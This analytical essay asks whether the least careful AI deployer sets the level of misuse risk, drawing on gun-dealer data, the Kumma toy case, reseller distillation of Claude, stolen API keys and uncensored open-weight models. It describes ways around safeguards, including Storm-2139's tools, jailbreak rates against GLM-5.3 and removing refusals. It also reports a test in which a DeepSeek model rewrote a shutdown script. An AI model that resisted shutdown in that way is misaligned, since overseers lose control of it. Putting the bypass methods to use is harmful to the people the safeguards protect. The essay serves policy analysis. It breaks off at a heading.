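The US gun market is older than the market for AI models and has better records. Thousands of licensed dealers sell guns from the same manufacturers, and some dealers take more care than others. When police recover a gun from a crime, the federal firearms agency, ATF, can often trace it to the shop that first sold it.

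ATF (2000) reported that 1,020 of the country's 83,272 gun dealers, or 1.2%, accounted for 57.4% of the guns traced to current dealers in 1998. About 86% of dealers had no traces. Chance can't explain this pattern, because if every dealer had been equally likely to be the source of a traced gun, about half would have had at least one trace and almost none would have had ten.

But dealers vary in size. A shop that sells half the guns in a county will probably sell about half the county's crime guns too, however careful it is. Wintemute, Cook and Wright noted in *Risk factors among handgun retailers for frequent and disproportionate sales of guns* (2005) that about 15% of US retailers request 80% of the background checks on buyers. Some people had therefore argued that the number of crime guns traced to a retailer reflects only how many guns it sells.

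Wintemute and colleagues tested this using California's records of handgun sales. They took the 421 retailers in the state that sold at least 100 handguns a year between 1996 and 2000, and counted how many of those handguns police later traced in connection with violent or firearm-related crimes.

The objection was partly right. The 421 retailers were 11.7% of those selling handguns in California, but they made 81.5% of the sales and sold 85.5% of the crime-linked handguns. They therefore sold more crime-linked handguns than small retailers mostly because they sold more handguns overall.

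However, sales did not explain the differences among the 421 retailers. Wintemute and colleagues identified 47 with more crime-linked handguns than chance would easily explain, given their sales. These 47 made 17.9% of the group's sales but sold 46.1% of its crime-linked handguns. Their handguns were about four times as likely to be linked to a crime as those from the other retailers. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, since a test like this could flag up to 21 of the 421 retailers by chance alone.

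This doesn't establish that the 47 were careless. ATF cautions that a dealer may unknowingly sell to someone buying for a criminal, or may have guns stolen. The records are also incomplete, since at the time ATF could identify the first dealer for only about 60% of trace requests. Wintemute and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the retailers' own behaviour or something outside their control, such as location or clientele.

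The share of a gun retailer's proposed sales that California blocked was a useful warning sign. The state blocks a sale if the law bars the buyer from owning a gun. For each extra percentage point blocked, the retailer's rate of crime-linked handguns was 43% higher, after adjusting for other factors. High-risk buyers seem to have gathered at particular shops. The closest equivalent for AI would be the share of a deployer's requests that the developer's safeguards block, which a developer can measure on its own API without waiting for harm to occur.

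The analogy with gun dealers is imperfect because a dealer has to hand over another gun for each sale, while one deployer can answer the same harmful request thousands of times. This could make harm from AI more concentrated than harm from guns. But the California results show why a list of the deployers with the most incidents wouldn't be enough to identify the careless ones.

### The missing denominator

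Nobody has published anything like the California data for AI, and incident databases are no substitute. OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), for example, is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents that classifies the Grok case using press coverage. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than an obscure one, so a database that relies on their articles will tend to exaggerate the share of harm that large deployers cause. Researchers who try to collect their own data may also meet resistance. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images on the network.

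To settle the question, somebody would need figures for each deployer of a given model:

- how many requests it handled in total
- how many of them were attempts to do harm
- how many of those attempts it let through
- how much harm followed.

Current evidence doesn't include the total number of requests each deployer handles. Dividing a deployer's harm by that number would distinguish a careless deployer from a large one. Researchers could then look for deployers with more harm than their usage predicts, as Wintemute and colleagues did for gun retailers, using their sales.

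Researchers could also use the number of harmful attempts at each deployer to estimate how readily misusers switch deployers. If many do, the least careful deployer should receive a much larger share of harmful attempts than of total traffic.

No single organisation has all these figures, because different companies see the traffic on different routes and nobody sees the traffic on private copies. Harm is even harder to attribute, because a fraud victim rarely knows which chatbot wrote the email.

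Even complete records would be weak evidence about small deployers. Suppose a typical deployer causes one serious harm per million requests. A deployer that is ten times as dangerous but has handled only 10,000 requests still has about a 90% chance of having caused none. Similarly, the 86% of gun dealers with no traces in 1998 weren't necessarily careful.

Test requests like the ones the Reuters reporters sent can avoid this problem, because a tester can send as many to a small deployer as to a large one. If a deployer refuses 50 in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it lets through less than about 6% of such requests. Somebody would still have to look at the deployer's traffic to find out how many real misusers it has.

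## API access: careless integrators and unauthorised resellers

In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys, exposed a toymaker as a careless integrator of OpenAI's API through test requests. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (2025), Murray, Cross and colleagues bought four toys with chatbots inside. One could not stay online long enough to test. The others were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; a stuffed rocket from Curio; and Miko 3, a small robot on wheels. The researchers set the child's age to five on the rocket and the robot, but Kumma had no age setting.

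Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could switch to other models through a web page. When the researchers asked about sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation, all three toys tended to change the subject or suggest asking an adult, though Kumma usually gave some information first.

The researchers then held longer conversations, of ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, running on GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones that nobody had asked about. Curio's rocket stayed within its limits. Miko 3 remembered so little of what had been said that a conversation could hardly develop.

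Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, again on GPT-4o. When they switched it to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches were for grown-ups. Murray and colleagues don't report asking both models the same questions, so their results can't show which was safer in a toy. News coverage sometimes confused the two models. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), for example, mentions the advice on lighting matches when explaining why OpenAI acted, although that advice came from Mistral's model.

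PIRG published its report on November 13. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had cut off FoloToy's access to its models, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. FoloToy had at first withdrawn only the bear, but now stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit. (Kumma later came back with a chatbot from a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, AFP reported.)

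Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes a statement from OpenAI that its rules on protecting minors apply to every developer using its API, and that "we monitor and enforce them". The suspension came only after outsiders had bought the bear, Kumma, and talked to it. OpenAI's monitoring may have already picked up something about Kumma, but OpenAI hasn't said so. When PIRG asked OpenAI before publication about companies that put its models in children's products, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies.

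### Why a model for adults failed in a toy

GPT-4o is working normally when it answers an adult's questions about sex, and it puts an adult in no danger by mentioning that knives are often in a kitchen drawer. The same answers are unsafe in a toy because the listener may be five years old. The model can't see who is listening and has only the words of the conversation and the integrator's standing instructions to work from.

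Much of the failure was therefore FoloToy's. It knew it was selling a teddy bear, and it could have filtered the bear's answers or kept conversations short. Miko 3's poor memory kept its conversations short, though it also made the toy duller. Murray and colleagues also note that FoloToy, unlike some of its competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

The model probably contributed too. In August 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. Kumma's behaviour fits that description, since it was fairly cautious at first and much less so later. But it's hard to say how much of the blame belongs to each company without FoloToy's instructions to the model, which would show whether GPT-4o failed to account for being told that its users were small children or was never told.

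Curio's rocket may also run on an OpenAI model, since Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If it does, two integrators with the same supplier got very different results, as we would expect from the first premise of the weakest-deployer argument. However, Murray and colleagues could not establish which models the rocket uses, and Curio's toys aren't foolproof. They cite a New York Times article in which somebody used more aggressive prompting to get another Curio toy to say where to find bleach and guns.

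OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it was supplying them to companies that make toys for younger children. It relied on those companies to make the models suitable. OpenAI offered them tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not tell whether the companies had to use the tools.

The case shows that a developer's safeguards don't always make up for an integrator's carelessness, even when every word passes through the developer's computers. It provides little evidence for or against premise 2, that people who intend harm can find careless deployers. The explicit conversations were with adult testers, who thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. Any child who heard something harmful from Kumma would have been given the bear, rather than having sought out a toy with weak filters.

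### Laboratories that bought access through resellers

The best evidence about people who do go looking comes from a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid other companies from distilling Claude without permission, and the company doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

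In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around these rules. It attributed to them more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories had reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

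Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation in September to seven laboratories and gave much larger numbers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
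| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total given |

These figures don't show how fast the practice grew, because the February totals have no dates and Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. The numbers for Alibaba are a little easier to compare. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had made over 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). That is about 640,000 a day, compared with about 1.6 million a day for the September figure. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic found it, or Anthropic at first missed a good part of it.

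These claims come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses and says its findings justify the restrictions it supports on selling advanced chips to China. It says it identified the laboratories "with high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. When TechInformed reported the February accusations, none of the three laboratories had responded publicly or answered media requests for comment. China's commerce ministry has said similar accusations by US officials have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

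*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, makes a more specific objection. It argues that Anthropic grouped breach of contract, the use of fake accounts and the secret forwarding of users' data under the label "distillation attack" to turn a commercial dispute into a matter for lawmakers. It is fair to distinguish these, because training on a competitor's answers may break its terms without endangering anybody. Anthropic's safety argument, that a distilled model picks up dangerous abilities but not the safeguards, concerns what the laboratories' models might later do.

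Others have made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation. In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint warning, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. This warning may not be fully independent evidence, since Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities.

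### What a reseller hides, and what it does not

Finding a reseller seems to be easy. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. Resellers like these advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, and pass on customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. A ZDNet Korea column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), puts the price at about a tenth of the official one.

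Anthropic's September report suggests part of the reason resellers can charge so little. It says that they often pay with stolen cards or use other people's credentials, and that some save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI laboratories. So two of the conditions for the weakest-link rule, good information and cheap access, seem to hold in this market. Many of the customers may be programmers who want a good model and can't buy it legally where they live.

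But Claude's training and Anthropic's classifiers usually still apply to dangerous requests sent through a reseller of this kind. The reseller does, however, keep the developer from knowing who is asking. A reseller whose business depends on hiding its customers has a strong reason not to pass on identifiers for them, and the account, payment and country that the developer sees may all be false.

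This matters most when no single request reveals the misuse. A request for help analysing data looks suspicious only when it is one of tens of thousands that are nearly identical, and a developer can recognise that pattern only if it can connect the accounts the requests come from. A reseller's accounts also carry requests from unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may not have looked unusual individually. Somebody who asks outright for help making a weapon gains much less from a reseller, because that request is just as recognisable whoever sends it.

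In some cases even the users didn't know which model they were using. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as its own model Kimi's. Most of the 5,380 accounts involved appeared to Anthropic to be in Singapore and Japan. One set of requests came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. According to the same report, DeepSeek did something similar, and forwarded requests from somebody working with data from a Russian defence agency.

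These users hadn't looked for a careless deployer of Claude, since as far as they knew they weren't using Claude. Their requests reached it because of the intermediary company's choices. Premise 2 therefore leaves out the possibility that a deployer can bring in users whom the developer would have refused and who never sought access.

The clearest support for premise 2 is Anthropic's account of Zhipu. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to draw out the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, which has extra protections in that area. When these protections spoiled the results, Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. But they were professionals with a large budget, and they were choosing between models rather than between deployers of one model. Anthropic also says that it picked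 the cases in its report because they were notable or new and that they aren't typical, so we can't infer from them how many ordinary misusers would take the same trouble.

### Customers who lose their keys

A misuser can also use a legitimate customer's account. Software identifies itself to an API with a key, a secret string of characters that works much like a password. Anybody who has the key can send requests in the customer's name, and the customer usually gets the bill.

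Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, which did this on a commercial scale. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, and in late July 2024 it discovered that strangers were using some of those customers' keys. By Microsoft's account, some members of the group made tools to bypass the service's safeguards, others sold the tools together with access to the stolen accounts, and the buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the group made "thousands" of prohibited images, and that some of the keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

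Microsoft says that the group collected credentials that customers had left publicly exposed. But Microsoft also said in its legal complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*, that the precise way the group got all the keys was unknown.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. A court order let it seize a website the group relied on. After the seizure and the unsealing of the court filings in January 2025, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. The sender of one email claimed that a single service selling this kind of access had more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft published but didn't confirm. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

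The companies that lost their keys were a different kind of weak point from FoloToy. A firm might build a harmless product on a model, with strict filters and careful checks on every user, and then leave its key in a public file. A thief with the key bypasses the firm's filters and user checks. Only the safeguards of the developer or cloud platform remain, and Storm-2139 was selling tools to defeat those. A developer that judged its customers by their products or content filters could easily have rated such a firm among its safest.

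A good reputation may even make the misuse harder to notice. Anthropic's September report describes hackers, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they breached. A provider can cancel a stolen key as soon as it knows about the theft, but until then the requests appear to come from a legitimate business.

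### What the developer gains by keeping the model

OpenAI cut off FoloToy within a day of the PIRG report, after which no Kumma bear could use OpenAI's models through FoloToy's account. Bans work less well against people who expect them. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time.

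Records of past traffic made that tracing possible. Anthropic also learned from them that some of the requests originated with customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek. Such records are useful even when they come too late to stop the first misuse.

The developer can also improve the model's safeguards for all users at once, including the customers of resellers it hasn't found. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it answers, which makes saved conversations less useful for training another model. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards worked against Zhipu without Anthropic having to identify it first. Safeguards like these are the strongest reason to doubt that the weakest deployer sets the risk on an API, because they don't depend on any deployer's honesty or care.

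The record on early detection is much poorer. A consumer group found the problem with Kumma, and the ShinyHunters affiliates had three weeks with a stolen key. Anthropic did catch MiniMax while its campaign was still running, before the company released the model it was training, but that campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges in all. Distillation is also unusually easy to detect because it takes a huge number of requests, which leave plenty of evidence. Someone who buys only five or six dangerous answers through a reseller leaves almost none. The developer's records and bans are unlikely to stop that person in time, so prevention depends almost entirely on whether the model and its classifiers detect the requests when they arrive.

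## Open weights: when anyone can be the deployer

Someone who downloads a model's weights to misuse it becomes the deployer, so they don't need a careless integrator, a reseller or a stolen API key. The developer can't see what they do with the model. Anyone with some technical skill can remove the trained refusals and share the altered copy.

This means that anyone who wants to can be the weakest deployer of an open-weight model. In the three-deployer model, suppose the 10% of misusers who are mobile each run an altered copy that refuses nothing, instead of going to the small deployer. The expected number of successes in 100 attempts rises from 7.8 to 11.8, and ten of those come from the private copies. Even if all three deployers then made their safeguards perfect, the total would fall by only 15%.

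The 10% is still a made-up figure, and much of the argument now depends on it. Premise 2 was originally that people who intend harm can find and use careless deployers. For open weights, it has to be that they can find a model without guardrails, get it running, and get something useful out of it.

### Millions of downloads

Models without guardrails are easy to find. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, published in July 2026 by the security company Malwarebytes, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 6,000 models that their own publishers had labeled as having no guardrails. Users downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. Publishers added 75 such models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the busiest month.

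Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found even more, but they counted something different. They started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored and traced how other models on the site were related to them. Their software classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models they examined as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 of these and all were uncensored, so the software probably produced few false positives.

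However, their definition includes models that never had guardrails. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is an early release from Mistral that other developers use as a starting point for their own. Their result also doesn't mean that two-thirds of the models on Hugging Face are uncensored, since the site already had about 700,000 language models by June 2024.

Downloads are a poor measure of harm. ThreatDown's figure works out to about 3,700 downloads per model, and any of those could be a hobbyist trying a model once or a server fetching the same file again. Many people have lawful reasons to want a model without refusals, such as writing erotic fiction or testing the security of their own systems. Downloads also don't show whether a model gave anyone an answer they couldn't have found elsewhere.

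Download counts can also understate use, because one copy can serve thousands of people. Among 188 AI web apps, Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran on uncensored models. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Much of what these apps offered was erotic role-play and uncensored chat, though some advertised help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. That is few compared with 22 million downloads, but criminals have little reason to disclose which model they use.

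The apps also bring back the careless third party, in this case a deployer that chooses a model without refusals and offers it through a website. Customers then don't need hardware or technical skill.

### What Hugging Face takes down

Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, but not from the computers of people who already have it. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) looked at how the company applies this policy to model variants without guardrails.

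In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had explicitly marketed the altered version for cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker found that another altered GLM-5.3 by the same uploader was still available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Other people's models also remained available, including some that their uploaders promoted for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed the first model and not the others.

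The policy is hard to enforce partly because it depends on a model's purpose. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that somebody designed it for crime, and a rule about purpose will mostly catch uploaders who state a bad one. But this ambiguity can't fully explain the gaps in enforcement. In July 2025, journalists working on Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent the company links to models for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent, which the policy plainly forbids. Hugging Face removed some and left others up. Lin and colleagues noted that it acted on uncensored models only after users reported them.

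It's unclear how effective stricter enforcement would be. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is quite different from making the resulting models available to everybody. Takedowns would therefore slow down people with little skill the most. Their effect would also be limited because a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

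Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, which are cloud-hosted AI tools that visitors can use through a web page. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). It gave each tool the same undisguised request to undress a woman in a picture, and seven complied. Only 3% of all the tools it audited had any moderation.

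The test was small, with nine tools and one request, and it doesn't measure how many real people these tools have been used on. It does show that someone may not need to download anything to misuse them. Hugging Face is also much closer to being a deployer here than when it only stores files, because it could require a filter on tools that run on its own service.

### The same model with and without filters

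In the Grok and toy cases, it was hard to separate what the deployer did from what the model did. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it tested the same open-weight DeepSeek model with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, but could not revise or veto the findings.

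In one group of tests, the model had a chance to rewrite a script that would shut it down. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In another group, the testers tried to get around the model's refusals, adapting their attacks as they went. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks.

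This is good evidence for premise 1, since the same model became much safer or less safe depending on what surrounded it. The shutdown result deserves less weight, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised such tests as tests. That result also concerns what a model does without being told to, so it is more relevant to accidents than to misuse. A well-meaning person who runs the bare model at home also takes on the risk of accidents.

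The comparison probably understates what a misuser gains from having the weights. Concordia AI tested the unaltered model through an API, so it kept its trained refusals even when the guardrails were off. Someone who downloads a guardrail-free variant doesn't face the trained refusals either.

On the other hand, DeepSeek's model was less capable of causing harm than the best closed models and the best open ones in all five areas that Concordia AI tested. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. A poorly protected model may do less damage than a well-protected one if it can't do very much.

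### What a private copy can do

Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything and can damage its other abilities, so the modified version is usually no more capable than the open model it came from. Open models also trail the best closed ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In October, the top eight models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed, and open models were a few months behind, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

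The gap can be shorter for a particular skill. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it too can build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without human help. In their tests for Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

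Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Anthropic's chief executive favours caution about open models. But twelve days earlier, US government evaluators had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 exploited known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, and that a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in a separate set of Anthropic's tests. The owner of a private copy can keep trying. Ten independent attempts at a 12% success rate would give a 72% chance of at least one success, though a model that fails on a difficult flaw once is likely to fail on it again.

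A gap of a few months helps most when defenders use it. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open model came out, according to Fasano and colleagues. The gap hardly matters for other harms, such as digitally undressing someone in a photograph, which doesn't take a frontier model. The tools that AI Forensics tested already do it.

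Hardware is another limit, though a weakening one. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) estimated in September that a computer able to run GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the model, costs between $5,000 and $15,000. An altered copy was available about a week after the release. The computer's price would put off a teenager with a grudge, but not a criminal gang. People can also rent the hardware, or use one of the many computers whose owners have left them open to strangers.

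Even a capable model on a suitable machine provides only part of what a crime requires. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to put such a page online and get victims to visit it. This resembles Herley's point that stolen passwords are not the scarce resource in password theft.

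Lambert had argued earlier in October that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release, and that Mythos Preview itself would have been more or less fine as an open model. By the end of October, after a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". The disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and reported flaws can be fixed. A month is also a short time to look for harm, since hackers may hold back a working exploit and victims may not find out for a while that they have been robbed.

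Open models also help defenders, sometimes with work that closed models block. When AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team first asked a leading commercial model to analyse the attack logs. According to ThreatDown, the model's guardrails blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the data private. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute also makes a political argument for open models, as a way to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. The case for better safeguards in open models is therefore stronger than the case for having no open models.

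### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusals don't last, a developer can try to release a model with less knowledge that could be used for harm. The main method is to filter the pretraining data, the text from which a model learns most of its knowledge. Anyone who wants to misuse the missing knowledge must then train it back into the model, which takes suitable data, computing power and some expertise.

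The most encouraging results come from biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites 2025 work in which removing text about biological hazards from a model's training data made it more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as standard methods applied after training did. Methods that try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject have done worse. The best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, each a small update to the weights.

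*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Its experiments left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion parameters. All but the smallest became worse at modelling viral proteins and no worse at modelling others. The effect was greater in larger models, which is encouraging for safety, though a 3-billion-parameter model is still small compared with leading chatbots.

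Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical text from the pretraining data and also repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting such text while it learned everything else. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model.

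The two studies used different models, subjects and measures, so multiplying this figure by the earlier one doesn't show that a model can be 200 times as resistant. A twentyfold increase may also leave the cost of retraining low. If retraining a filtered model cost $500, Glarou and Jaggi's method might raise that to $10,000, which plenty of groups could afford.

Only one attacker has to retrain the model and upload the result, because everyone else can then download it. The safeguards therefore have to withstand the most determined attacker who is willing to share, which is much harder than withstanding a typical one. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this burdensome.

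Filtering doesn't always work, even before anybody attacks it. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and works poorly on narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

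Cybersecurity is an especially awkward case because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to repair it. A filter thorough enough to stop GLM-5.3 from writing exploits might well have made it a bad programmer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges this problem with dual-use knowledge but still considers filtering the safer choice while safeguards added after training remain so weak. It also offers a partial solution, since a developer can teach the missing material back to its own copy fairly efficiently, while an adversary would need considerable resources to do the same. The developer could then publish the filtered version and keep the fuller one behind an API.

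*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later. Filtering therefore hinders a novice who doesn't know where to start more than an expert who already has the right papers and wants help applying them.

Data filtering also protects only the models whose developers choose to do it. If one developer filters its data carefully and another publishes an equally capable model without filtering, people who want to misuse a model can download the second. The least careful party that matters may then be a developer, and the first model's deployers can't make up for that developer's lack of filtering, however careful they are.

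## Whether harm moves when a weak deployer is shut out

Premise 4 was that harm prevented at a weak deployer does not simply reappear elsewhere. In the three-deployer example with 10% of misusers mobile, about 6.5 of the 7.8 successes per 100 attempts happen through the small deployer. If the developer cuts it off and the misusers who happened to be its customers move to the medium deployer, the new total depends on what the mobile misusers do.

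| What mobile misusers do | Their success rate | Total successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the small deployer (no ban) | 60% | 7.8 |
| Find a replacement that is nearly as careless | 50% | 6.3 |
| Use the medium deployer | 5% | 1.8 |
| Give up | 0% | 1.3 |

When all the misusers shut out of the weak deployer move to the medium one, total harm still falls by 77%, nearly as much as if they had given up. This makes premises 2 and 4 easier to reconcile, because misusers who can switch deployers cause much less harm after switching if their next choice is much worse for misuse.

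How long misusers take to find a replacement also matters. If mobile misusers have access to a nearly-as-careless deployer for half the year and only to the medium deployer for the other half, the average total is about four. Shutting out a careless deployer can therefore be worthwhile even if another always turns up eventually.

### Kumma comes back

FoloToy was selling its Kumma teddy bear again within two weeks of losing OpenAI's models. AFP checked the company's website on November 27, 2025, and found the bear on sale for the same $99, according to Malay Mail (2025). According to the site, the bear now used ByteDance's Coze platform.

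FoloToy may have kept some access to OpenAI's models after OpenAI banned it. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the web page where owners choose Kumma's model also listed two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Neither company responded when asked whether OpenAI had restored access. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 when PIRG investigated it again in 2026, but OpenAI told PIRG that the ban remained in place. FoloToy could have been advertising a model it didn't have, or could have opened an account under another name.

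A new account would have been easy to get. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to do with its models. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

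So the ban did not keep Kumma off the market for long, but the harm doesn't seem to have returned. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that when PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy credits tighter limits on topics and new safeguards in its own cloud system, and notes that its toys don't rely on any single model provider. PIRG's retest can't show whether the new safeguards or a new model made the difference. It is also unclear how much FoloToy was responding to the ban and how much to terrible publicity just before Christmas.

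The December tests also found that a toy rabbit from the Chinese company Alilo would discuss kinks. Alilo, which makes products for children up to age six, advertised the rabbit as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from its domain. There is no sign that anybody bought the rabbit because Kumma had improved, so this isn't evidence of displacement. But banning one careless integrator doesn't stop the others, and the developer may not know who they all are.

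### Banned accounts come back too

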